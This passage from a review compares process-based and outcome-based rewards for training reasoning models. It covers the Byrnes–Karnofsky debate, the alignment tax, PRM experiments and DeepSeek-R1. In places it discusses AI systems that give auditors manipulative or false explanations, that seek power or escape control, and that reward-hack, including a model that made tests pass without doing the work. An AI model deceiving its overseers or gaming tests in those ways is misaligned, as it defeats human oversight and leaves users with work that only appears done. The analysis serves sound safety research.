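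Deception is harder to rule out because it can happen within a single step. Byrnes agrees that training on audits rewards an AI for proposals that look better than they are. He expects the AI's explanations of its proposals to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the auditors cannot check. The adviser might describe its accounting trick as bringing the shops into line with industry practice, and an auditor who knows little about accounting might score it highly.

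Karnofsky answered that a habit of overselling proposals is not the kind of tendency that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively accepted this. The AI learns to win a good score for one printout, and it gets no reward for using that printout to gain an advantage later. This is reassuring only if a single approved step cannot do great damage. If an auditor approves a transfer of the company's savings because of a false explanation, the money is lost even though the AI never planned beyond that audit.

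A further objection is that a trained system may pursue something other than what training rewarded. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) judged safety proposals separately on outer alignment (whether the training objective is a good one) and inner alignment (whether the trained system adopts it). Process-based objectives mainly address outer alignment. Byrnes argues that an AI needs expectations about the future to predict what auditors will say, since auditors care about consequences. Preferences about the future might therefore form during training and even improve the AI's audit scores. In unfamiliar circumstances, those preferences could lead it to take a drastic action it had never attempted before, and feedback would come too late to correct it.

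Karnofsky considered such a failure noticeably less likely than one caused by rewarding unintended outcomes. Byrnes considered it a massive unsolved problem and did not think process-based training made it easier to solve. Their disagreement depends partly on how future AI will work. Byrnes assumed systems that learn mostly through reinforcement and planning, and he warned that his conclusions might not apply to AI built from language models. Both accept the narrower claim that approval in advance stops training from gradually reinforcing power-seeking that nobody noticed.

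### The alignment tax

A safer training method reduces risk only if developers use it. An alignment tax is the performance or cost penalty of choosing a safer method. Byrnes illustrates it with two companies, one whose head insists on process-based supervision and another whose head lets the engineers build the most powerful AI they can by any method. The tax is how much more powerful the second company's AI is.

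Hubinger treated competitiveness as seriously as safety. He assessed each of the eleven proposals on the two kinds of alignment, and also on training competitiveness (whether developers could train the system at a reasonable cost) and performance competitiveness (whether it would perform as well as its rivals). A company with a high alignment tax may lose customers and investment to companies with a lower one. If that happens throughout an industry, the most capable systems will come from whichever methods perform best, however dangerous those are. Lightman and colleagues also recognised this pressure, and they hoped their finding of a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics would encourage adoption of process supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* made that hope conditional on the results generalising.

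Byrnes thought the tax might be zero or negative for the AI systems of 2023, but would become enormous for systems able to transform the economy. He asks readers to imagine writing an email while believing that the world will end just before they press "send", and that their boss will then judge the email without sending it. Even a lazy employee normally knows that the recipient may reply and that a performance review is coming. An AI trained this way has no such stake in what happens next. Only the auditor's judgement connects its work to the project's success, and Byrnes gives several reasons to expect that connection to be weak.

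One is the context an auditor needs. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This could be an excellent question, but an auditor would need to know a great deal about the design and about metallurgy to tell. Because the AI will offer whichever proposal scores best, the auditor has to pick out the one that advances the project from perhaps a thousand or a million that look similar, rather than just confirm that a proposal is reasonable. An audit that thorough could require repeating much of the project.

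The same difficulty affects steps that gather information. An AI working on laser sensors for cars might say it is unsure about a safety rule and propose buying the official standard for $225. The auditor cannot tell whether the AI is really unsure, so training rewards requests that look as though they would resolve an AI's confusion, which may differ from the requests that actually would.

Byrnes's last example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a famous match. The move worked for reasons that human experts could not see in advance, so an AI that depends on their approval would have no incentive to play it. Christiano had conceded a version of this point on Arbital. Although Hugh would rate Arthur's actions higher than any alternative, a better agent might choose actions with consequences that Hugh would welcome but could not have anticipated.

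These arguments are strongest where good work is hard to recognise before it succeeds. Elsewhere, an approval-trained AI could outperform its overseer, because people can often judge proposals they could not have thought of. A mathematician, for example, can check a proof she would never have found. Auditors can also spend longer on a decision than the AI did and use AI tools to investigate it. Byrnes agreed that thorough, AI-assisted audits would reduce the tax but not remove it. He also worried that his objections might have good answers he had missed. He offered no measurements, so the size of the tax remained a matter of judgement.

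### Ought's forecast

Ought had expected developers to feel this pressure. Its April 2022 essay calls outcome-based optimization an attractor, a state that systems tend to drift into and that is hard to leave. A developer might begin with a question-answering system that has separate parts for writing web searches, extracting relevant passages and summarising them. People can train and check each part on its own. But the developer also tracks how users rate the final answers, and can almost always improve those ratings by adjusting all the parts together. After enough adjustment, the search-writing part produces searches that lead to better ratings but no longer make sense to a person.

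Process-based systems might also tend to stay process-based. Ought imagined a system in which one component proposes changes and another rejects any that would make the components' roles less clear, even if they improve results. Ought acknowledged that this tendency looks much narrower than the corresponding one for outcome-based systems. A reader asked why the people maintaining a system would install such a component when they would be under strong pressure to optimize for the outcome metric. The reader thought modular systems had a better chance of winning on price, because many products could share the cost of training a general-purpose part.

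Ought found little encouragement in the history of machine learning. Researchers in image recognition and language processing had started with structured systems and replaced them with networks trained end to end, which performed much better. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on processes. Stuhlmüller and Byun still considered the contest undecided. They thought impressive results from process-based feedback could change researchers' habits, and that trouble with early advanced systems would probably lead people to switch for the most dangerous uses if a workable alternative existed by then.

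### The exchange of July 2025

Three years later, some people in AI safety thought outcome-based training had won. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) presented the readable reasoning of current models as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter recalled that the safety community had agreed a couple of years earlier to prioritize process-based reinforcement learning. The commenter supported this with quotes from Anthropic's *Core views*, Uesato and colleagues, and Lightman and colleagues, and asked why the idea had since lost support.

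The commenter's main explanation was that outcome-based training seemed to perform better, and that advocating the alternative "no longer makes much sense when it is uncompetitive". The change had also become less alarming. Outcome-based training had not yet produced the opaque reasoning that some people feared. It had caused plenty of reward hacking, but this was mostly visible in the models' reasoning traces, at least when developers did not also train on the traces. The commenter concluded more generally that developers will abandon safety commitments under pressure if doing so improves capabilities and poses no serious, immediate danger.

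Rohin Shah, a senior author of both this paper and *MONA*, disputed the history. He remembered many people at OpenAI preferring outcome rewards for safety reasons, because they did not want training to put pressure on the chain of thought. He estimated that perhaps five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees favoured process-based training on safety grounds. He did not know what had happened at Anthropic but doubted that the idea had been central there. Another participant similarly recalled that some safety researchers had tried to resist the move to outcome rewards but most had not. These are recollections and not a survey, but they cast doubt on the idea that outcome rewards overturned a settled consensus.

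Shah also rejected the conclusion. He still favoured process-based training, and described *MONA* as the most direct experimental work on the safety idea behind it. He did not think he would ever have opposed outcome rewards for short tasks whose results a program can verify. He was concerned about "long-horizon fuzzy tasks", which take a long time and have no clear test of success. He saw some signs that developers would use outcome-based training for these tasks too, but considered the question unsettled because reasoning models had existed for only about a year.

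In his view, the successes of outcome-based training in mathematics and programming came in an area where the safety argument had required little. They would count against process-based objectives only if they also predicted what will work on long, loosely defined tasks. Some people who took the safety concern seriously expected that they would. The participant who remembered events as Shah did thought process-based training was worth exploring separately and opposed mixing it with outcome-based training, but predicted that the process-based approach would not be competitive.

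### The inference in four premises

To get from the success of outcome rewards to the conclusion that process-based objectives cannot compete, one needs four premises:

1. Outcome rewards beat process rewards in mathematics and code.
2. They won because they judged outcomes, and not for some other reason such as having a more reliable grader.
3. Models that score steps fairly represent process-based objectives.
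4. The result carries over to open-ended work.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. An experiment that compares a program checking final answers with a neural network scoring steps changes both what is graded and how often the grader is wrong. Outcome rewards could do better in such a comparison simply because the program makes fewer mistakes.

Step-scoring models may also be poor substitutes for an overseer's approval. Combining Monte Carlo scores with ordinary reinforcement learning does not implement the objective that Karnofsky and Christiano had in mind, so disappointing results from those scores may be weak evidence about that objective.

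Outcome rewards lose much of their advantage on open-ended work if nobody can measure the outcome. Mathematics problems have stored answers and code has tests, but public policy decisions have neither. Outcome rewards may keep their advantage if developers find good enough substitutes for these checks. Profit is an obvious candidate for a model that gives business advice.

Refuting one of the premises would undermine the inference, but it would not show that process-based objectives are competitive. Byrnes published his case for a high alignment tax before the reasoning models existed, and it does not depend on how they were trained. If an overseer cannot tell which question to the bolt supplier would help the project, results in mathematics do not solve that problem.

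## Early evidence that grading steps picks better answers

Experiments published before 2024 gave little evidence that outcome rewards beat process rewards in mathematics. A team at DeepMind found in 2022 that the two approaches reached similar accuracy, and a team at OpenAI reported in 2023 that grading steps worked clearly better. The later success of outcome rewards does not contradict these findings, because most of them concern choosing among answers that a model has already written, and the 2023 study did not train the answering model by reinforcement learning.

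### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues started from a model with 70 billion parameters and measured two kinds of error on GSM8K. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. A program can count wrong answers, but measuring trace error required human raters, who checked 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

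In the most outcome-based method, the model saw only five worked examples, all in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it to imitate those that ended in the correct answer. They repeated this for five rounds and kept the best version. This simple form of reinforcement learning discards failed attempts rather than penalising them. The process-based alternative trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. People wrote every step of those solutions, but the method uses no process reward.

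At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the researchers chose the most common final answer by majority vote. With a reward model, they added the scores of all solutions that shared an answer and chose the answer with the highest total. In the table, the low end of each range counts only errors that both raters marked, and the high end counts errors that either rater marked.

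| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
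| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The two approaches had similar final-answer error rates, at 23.5% and 22.3% without a reward model and 16.6% and 14.8% with one. The outcome-based method also required much less human effort, because people had to label only one to four tokens per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

The reasoning differed more. Uesato and colleagues' best result from training directly on final answers was a trace error of 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12, the right answer.

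The 12.4% figure comes from a model that never trained on human-written solutions. A model trained first on human solutions and then on final answers had a trace error of only 3.7% when an ORM chose its output. The ranges are too wide for small differences to be meaningful. The experiment is fairly good evidence that rewarding answers alone does not teach sound reasoning to a model that starts from a handful of examples, but much weaker evidence that a model needs process rewards once it has learned from good solutions.

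The ORM provided much of the benefit of step labels without being trained on them, since its predictions matched human step labels better than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from. The researchers also used the ORM instead of the answer check to choose which solutions the five-example model should imitate during training. Trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% and final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%. They suggested that this was because the answer check accepted any solution with the right answer, while the ORM favoured solutions with correct reasoning. Here a learned grader selected better training data than an exact check did, but developers later found the reverse in much longer training runs.

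Training on PRM scores was the study's only direct test of a process reward, and it gave no advantage over training on ORM scores. The two trained models performed almost equally well when a grader chose among 96 solutions. When each model gave a single answer without a grader, the PRM-trained model got 34.4% wrong, the ORM-trained model 31.2%, and the model trained on final answers 35.0%. However, the PRM was at a disadvantage because it learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions. It also started from the ORM's parameters, so the two graders were closely related.

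### A rule for choosing between them

Uesato and colleagues concluded from these results and the wider safety literature that outcome feedback suits tasks with "a reliable and complete evaluation metric", and process feedback suits most others. Computer chip layout is a good candidate for outcome feedback because engineers can measure a chip's power consumption and area, while judging each design decision in advance would take detailed expert knowledge. Process feedback can be a better fit for question answering, because even a correct answer is hard to rely on if the user cannot see which sources led to it.

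Whether a measure is complete depends on what people want from the work. A matching final answer is enough for someone who only needs the number, but not for a student who needs the explanation. Competition mathematics and programming with thorough tests come close to meeting both conditions, so the rule would lead us to expect the later success of outcome rewards in those fields. It gives no reason to expect the same success in business advice or public policy.

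It also doesn't guarantee that process feedback will perform well there. Uesato and colleagues thought process-based approaches would need better human understanding to be competitive in general, perhaps with AI systems helping people judge the work. Byrnes raised a similar concern about auditors who cannot tell which proposals will help a project.

### Competition problems and PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more human feedback. They built their largest reward models from GPT-4 and trained the PRM on the 800,000 step labels in PRM800K. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH test problems, and each grader picked one solution per problem. The PRM's choice had the correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

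A large sample helps most when correct solutions are rare. One problem asked for a simpler form of $\tan 100^\circ + 4\sin 100^\circ$, which equals $-\sqrt{3}$. The model solved it in roughly two of 1,860 attempts (about 0.1%), and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. A majority vote would almost certainly miss an answer that rare. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the sample grew, because a wider search found wrong solutions that the ORM scored highly. The PRM's accuracy did not fall. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM scored 63.8%.

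This comparison was not entirely fair, since the two graders had learned from different solutions. For most of PRM800K, the researchers chose to show labellers solutions that an earlier PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. They estimated from smaller experiments that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. They trained the ORM on a random sample of solutions about ten times as large as the PRM's training set.

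Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with small models, which had used about 200 times less computation in their initial training. They trained three series of graders on identical solutions and varied only the labels:

- The large PRM labelled each step up to the first mistake.
- The large PRM labelled the whole solution, counting it as correct only if every step passed.
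- A program labelled the whole solution by checking its final answer.

Graders trained on step labels chose best from 500 solutions per problem, whatever the size of the training set. Graders trained on the large PRM's labels for whole solutions came next, ahead of those trained on labels from checking only the final answer. Answer checking rewards solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

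The comparison between the first two conditions is the most informative because the same grader supplied both sets of labels. Its mistakes affected both, so the advantage of the step labels must come largely from their extra detail. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so a label of "wrong" adds little information. Knowing where the error is helps the reward model learn what to look for. One limitation is that the small graders were learning to copy the large PRM that supplied the labels, and not human judgement directly.

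Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference from the DeepMind result mainly to the amount of data. Their curves suggested that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that a larger amount of process supervision performs better than outcome supervision.

Later tests found a smaller advantage, or none. Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and had it choose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It averaged 64.9% across seven test sets, while majority voting averaged 66.2%. On average, it still located errors better than their PRMs trained only on Monte Carlo labels. Their strongest PRM averaged 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for an ORM of the same size. With only eight solutions, a grader has little room to improve on a vote, and the PRM800K solutions used for training came from a different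 model. Best-of-N accuracy also depends only on final answers, so a PRM can lose accuracy by correctly rejecting a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that existing PRMs also did worse than majority voting on answers from two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

### The "negative alignment tax"

Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. This is a reasonable description for the task they measured, since the grader that learned from human judgements of each step selected correct mathematics answers more often than their other grader.

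Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the answering model by reinforcement learning, which they called "a natural next step." Both graders chose from solutions by the same unchanged model, so the experiment could not show whether step rewards would train a better model than outcome rewards, or what such a model's reasoning would look like. The claim about an alignment tax is therefore narrower than the term may suggest, because it usually refers to what developers give up to build a whole AI system more safely.

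In OpenAI's published experiments, the step labels trained only the reward model, and the model that wrote the solutions received no reward for its steps. OpenAI's announcement blurred this distinction. It described training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and gave as a safety benefit that process supervision directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Using the reward model to choose among solutions can still change which reasoning a user sees, but the main results counted correct final answers and did not measure whether the chosen reasoning was safer or easier to understand.

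The experiment also left out reinforcement learning from a verifier, the method that later succeeded. A verifier checks a final answer against the correct one, which a developer has for training problems but a user with a new problem does not. It can therefore supply rewards during training but cannot choose among solutions afterwards. Any practical test of selection has to use a grader that works without the answer, such as an ORM or a PRM, so the PRM was only shown to beat another learned grader.

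That performance also required hundreds of thousands of human labels to train the grader and 1,860 solutions to every test problem. *DeepSeek-R1* later reported 97.3% on the same 500 problems for a model giving one answer at a time. The comparison isn't controlled, because the later model started from a much stronger base. DeepSeek-V3, which shares that base, scored 90.2%. Still, the later result shows that the accuracy of a selection method in 2023 was weak evidence about the best way to train a model.

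The result is still useful evidence that, at least in mathematics, judging steps does not have to reduce performance, but it did not show that training on those judgements would be competitive.

### Step rewards inside reinforcement learning

In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters by GRPO, once with a reward for the whole answer and once with a reward for each step. The model trained with step rewards scored higher on both benchmarks. The paper plots the accuracy curves but gives no numerical margin, so the size of the gain can only be estimated roughly.

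In the step-reward version, a PRM scores every step of every answer in the group. The algorithm subtracts the mean of all these scores and divides by their standard deviation. It then gives each token the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later ones:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{j \,\ge\, s(t)} \tilde{r}_{i,j}$$

Here $s(t)$ is the step that contains token $t$, and $\tilde{r}_{i,j}$ is the adjusted score of step $j$ in answer $i$.

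Suppose a group has two answers of three steps each. The PRM scores the first answer's steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and scores every step of the second 0.9. The mean is 0.767 and the standard deviation is 0.298, so each 0.9 is normalized to +0.45 and the 0.1 to −2.24. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its step onward, which gives −1.34, −1.79 and −2.24 for the first answer's steps and +1.34, +0.89 and +0.45 for the second's. With a single score per answer, every token would get −1 in the worse answer and +1 in the better one.

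The step version assigns credit better because it penalises the bad step most. But it also makes the two sound steps before that one less likely, because the algorithm passes later rewards back to them. The PRM also learned from Monte Carlo labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The winning method therefore still optimised for correct results rather than a process-based objective, though with more detailed feedback along the way.

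Both versions of GRPO used learned reward models, so the experiment compared rewards that differed in detail, not a learned grader with an answer check. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a method that used answer checking, in which the model was repeatedly trained on its own correct solutions. GRPO with either reward model beat it. But that method gave every correct solution equal weight and never penalised wrong ones, so the difference could have come from the algorithm rather than the grader. The comparison did not include GRPO with rule-based rewards, the combination that *DeepSeek-R1* later made famous.

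### From choosing answers to training a model

Best-of-N selection can make any given answer at most $N$ times as likely. Suppose that one solution in a million contains a mistake that the grader rates very highly. With 1,860 solutions per problem, a solution with that mistake would be selected for at most about one problem in 540. The main training run in *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, or about 9.2 million answers in one pass. The same mistake would turn up about nine times in that pass. Each time, a high reward would make similar answers more likely in later batches, giving the grader more chances to reward them.

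*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures how far each method moves a model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-N selection, the formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives about 1.2 for eight answers, 6.5 for 1,860, and only 10 for 60,000, so selection stays close to the original model even with tens of thousands of samples. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the previous update produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates.

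A larger divergence does not necessarily mean more damage. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true quality than best-of-N selection before further training reduced it. An imperfect grader can therefore be useful for a limited amount of training, and developers can also update it as the model changes. In a separate experiment, *DeepSeekMath* retrained its reward model on new answers from the policy because the old one might no longer be adequate. Even careful human labels can be wrong, and the paper cites an estimate that about 20% of those in PRM800K were.

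*DeepSeek-R1* reported that a PRM was good at reranking a model's answers, but that its benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was limited relative to the extra computation it required. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) recorded an agent training run in which the process reward kept rising after the true success rate had begun to fall. Standard tests may not reveal this weakness. According to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), researchers usually evaluate PRMs by how well they locate errors or rank correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning. Those tests do not directly examine what happens when a model writes its reasoning to maximise the PRM's score.

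## Training on final answers alone

When a program grades a model by comparing its answer with a stored one, the model has no learned score to inflate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with this reward signal and little else. R1-Zero is strong evidence that rewarding final answers works at large scale. It also became the best-known evidence that outcome rewards beat process rewards in mathematics and code, but it is much weaker evidence for that claim because DeepSeek did not publish a matching run with step rewards.

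### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage to see what the rewards would produce by themselves. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The template included no advice on how to reason or whether to check the work.

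At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and two fixed rules scored them. The accuracy reward depended on whether a boxed mathematics answer matched the correct one, or whether a program passed a set of test cases. The format reward went to answers that put the reasoning between the right markers. GRPO then compared each answer's reward with the mean for the 16 answers to the same question. When all 16 follow the format, they receive the same format reward, so subtracting the mean cancels it and the answers differ only in their accuracy reward.

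Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an exam with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about five problems solved to about 23. These figures come from the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*; the January 2025 version gave a final accuracy of 71.0%. DeepSeek averaged accuracy over 16 answers per problem, which removes much of the luck from individual answers, but 30 problems is still a small test. Taking a majority vote over many answers raised the score to 86.7%.

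The traces also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. The model began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches, and DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of either behavior. In one excerpt, an intermediate version of the model tried to find the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then started again from the original equation. The excerpt ends before the final answer, so it doesn't show whether rechecking helped on that problem. Rechecking probably did help on average, because GRPO makes a behavior more common when it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

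Some of the late improvement came from letting the model write longer answers. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and average length jumped.

The method also depended on a strong starting model. DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen-32B-Base, a much smaller model, for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another copy, trained to imitate solutions collected with the help of DeepSeek's larger model, reached 72.6%. This fits how GRPO works, since a model that rarely finds a right answer has little to learn from.

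### What R1 added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, which is unsurprising when no reward depended on anyone understanding it. DeepSeek built a second model, R1, to fix this. It went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable solutions | 59.0% |
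| Reasoning reinforcement learning | Rewarded correct answers and consistent language | 74.0% |
| Second fine-tuning | Retrained the base model on about 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% |
| Final reinforcement learning | Used answer checks for reasoning and learned preference rewards for general tasks | 79.8% |

The cold start made the model's output easier to read but left its score well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and the model caught up only after the remaining stages. For the second fine-tuning, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from the model produced by the reasoning stage and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages or long, chaotic passages. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.

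R1's reasoning stage rewarded features of the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. DeepSeek added a language reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language, directly to the accuracy reward. The language reward applied whether or not the answer was correct, and it did not measure whether the reasoning steps were valid. DeepSeek found that it slightly reduced accuracy but kept it because people preferred the more readable reasoning.

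Among the reasoning benchmarks, R1 gained most over R1-Zero in programming. In the January 2025 figures, R1 scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent coding problems, and R1-Zero scored 50.0%. Their ratings on the contest site Codeforces were 2,029 and 1,444. Fine-tuning contributed to those gains along with the rewards, so R1 shows the effect of outcome rewards less clearly than R1-Zero does. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair real software projects, R1 solved 49.2% of tasks and the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 solved 42.0%. DeepSeek said this lead was modest because it had very little reinforcement learning data for software engineering.

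### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping process reward models

In the January 2025 version of the paper, DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons.

The first was that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. A solution to a school math problem might have one calculation per line, so each line can be treated as a step. But a trace of several thousand tokens can contain a guess, a numerical test of the guess, a retraction and a new plan, and it isn't obvious where one step ends or whether an abandoned guess counts as a mistake.

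DeepSeek's second reason was that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It thought that automatic labels from models might not be good enough and that human labelling would not scale. At ten steps per answer, the 800,000 labels in PRM800K would cover 80,000 answers, about 1.5% of the number R1-Zero generated in training. A PRM is supposed to generalise from its labels, but it would have to be reliable on the other 98.5% of answers, which come from a constantly changing policy.

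DeepSeek argued that using a learned reward model to score each step inevitably leads to reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy takes more computation and complicates the training procedure.

Of these difficulties, only defining a step is specific to process rewards. A sufficiently accurate step checker would remove the difficulty of judging steps, as proof checkers already do for formal proofs. Reward hacking and the need for retraining are problems for any learned reward model, including one that grades only final answers. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* already gave these two reasons for using neither an outcome nor a process reward model in R1-Zero. The later version extends the policy to reasoning tasks in general and rejects learned reward models "whether outcome-based or process-based".

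DeepSeek's main decision was to use a fixed check instead of a learned grader. A controlled comparison of outcome and process rewards would need the same base model, questions and amount of computation, and graders of comparable accuracy. DeepSeek published no such comparison at large scale. It did not report how large its PRM experiments were, where the labels came from, how it combined step scores or what accuracy the resulting models reached, so readers cannot tell how far those models fell short of R1-Zero. DeepSeek said the benefit of PRMs was too small to justify the extra computation, which suggests there was some benefit. It also warned that its failures did not show that PRMs cannot produce good reasoning models.

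DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, without success. In this method, a program explores many partial solutions and a value model estimates which are worth extending. DeepSeek planned to train both the policy and the value model on the solutions the search found, then search again with the improved models. This approach had worked for Go, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board does, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that judged partial solutions well enough. The PRM had the same weakness, since it also relied on a neural network to judge unfinished work.

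The premise that outcome rewards beat process rewards therefore holds in a limited sense. The most successful published recipe of early 2025 rewarded final answers and used no PRMs. Only much smaller experiments have addressed whether equally accurate step rewards would have done worse.

### Kimi k1.5 and Tülu 3

In January 2025, the same week as DeepSeek, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described its own reasoning model in *Kimi k1.5*. Moonshot reported scores of 77.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.2% on a 500-problem selection from MATH, and stressed that it had not needed tree search, value functions or process reward models.

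Moonshot's argument for leaving out a value function is also a clear defence of rewarding only the final answer. Suppose a model is halfway through a problem and could continue with either a correct step or a mistaken one. An ideal value function would give the mistaken step a lower score, and training would discourage it. Moonshot hypothesised that making the mistake, noticing it and recovering is useful practice for long problems. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the whole sequence of error and recovery earns full credit. The argument applies equally to PRMs whose labels count everything from the first mistake onwards as wrong. A drawback is that the same reward also gives full credit for a mistake that the model never notices and that happens not to affect the answer.

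*Kimi k1.5* also casts doubt on the idea that these systems worked because of a fixed rule. Mathematics answers can take many equivalent forms, so Moonshot used a neural network to decide whether the model's answer matched the reference answer. In manual spot checks, a version that only produced a score was right 84.4% of the time. A version that reasoned in writing before deciding was right 98.5% of the time, and Moonshot used it to train its policy. Although Moonshot's grader was learned, both DeepSeek and Moonshot checked mathematics answers against known correct ones.

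Models could still hack a reward based on an answer key, so Moonshot excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a model can guess, and proof questions, which a final-answer check cannot grade. To make rewards for lucky guesses rarer, it also had a model guess each remaining answer eight times without reasoning, and discarded the question if any guess was right.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, had used the approach a couple of months earlier and named it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". This reinforcement learning was the last of three main training stages, after fine-tuning on examples and training on preferences. The model received a reward of 10 if its answer passed a check and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts came from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions that a program can verify,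 such as a word limit.

The improvements were small compared with R1-Zero's. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The model was much smaller than R1-Zero, it had already learned much from the earlier stages, and the run was short. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the result of the check, but this made the results noisier without improving them, so they used the check alone. That experiment supports DeepSeek's preference for fixed checks, but it isn't evidence against process rewards, because the reward model graded whole responses rather than steps.

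### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning that taught it to use its chain of thought productively. Accuracy kept improving with more training computation and more time spent on each problem. The announcement did not identify the reward, the algorithm or the training tasks.

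Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI trained o1. OpenAI had published PRM800K a year earlier, and some early attempts to reproduce o1, such as the open-source project OpenR, combined process reward models with search. DeepSeek's success without either made it seem less likely that o1 had used them, but it cannot show what OpenAI did.

Two details in the announcement are relevant to the question but do not settle it. On AIME 2024, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. So OpenAI still found a learned grader useful for choosing answers, though it did not say whether that grader scored steps or whole solutions. OpenAI also said it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or users' preferences if it wanted to monitor the model's thinking. This rules out some rewards on the reasoning,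 but not obviously a reward for mathematically valid steps.

OpenAI researchers later described a reasoning model that, while training on programming tasks, learned to make the tests pass without doing the work. At least some of that model's reward must therefore have come from passing tests. The disclosure does not cover mathematics or show whether OpenAI also rewarded individual steps, so o1 is not evidence that either outcome rewards or process rewards work better.

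### Test suites as rewards

For contest programming, the tests are pairs of inputs and expected outputs. Where tests were missing, Moonshot generated them automatically. It ran each new input through ten previously accepted solutions and kept the input if at least seven gave the same output.

Training on repairs to existing software takes more preparation. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team starts with a change that programmers made to a public project to fix a reported problem, and separates the repair from the tests that came with it. The team then restores the project to its state before the repair, inside an isolated environment. The tests must fail on this old version and pass once the repair is applied, which confirms that they detect the problem. An agent receives the problem report and edits the project, and its reward depends only on whether the tests then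 pass.

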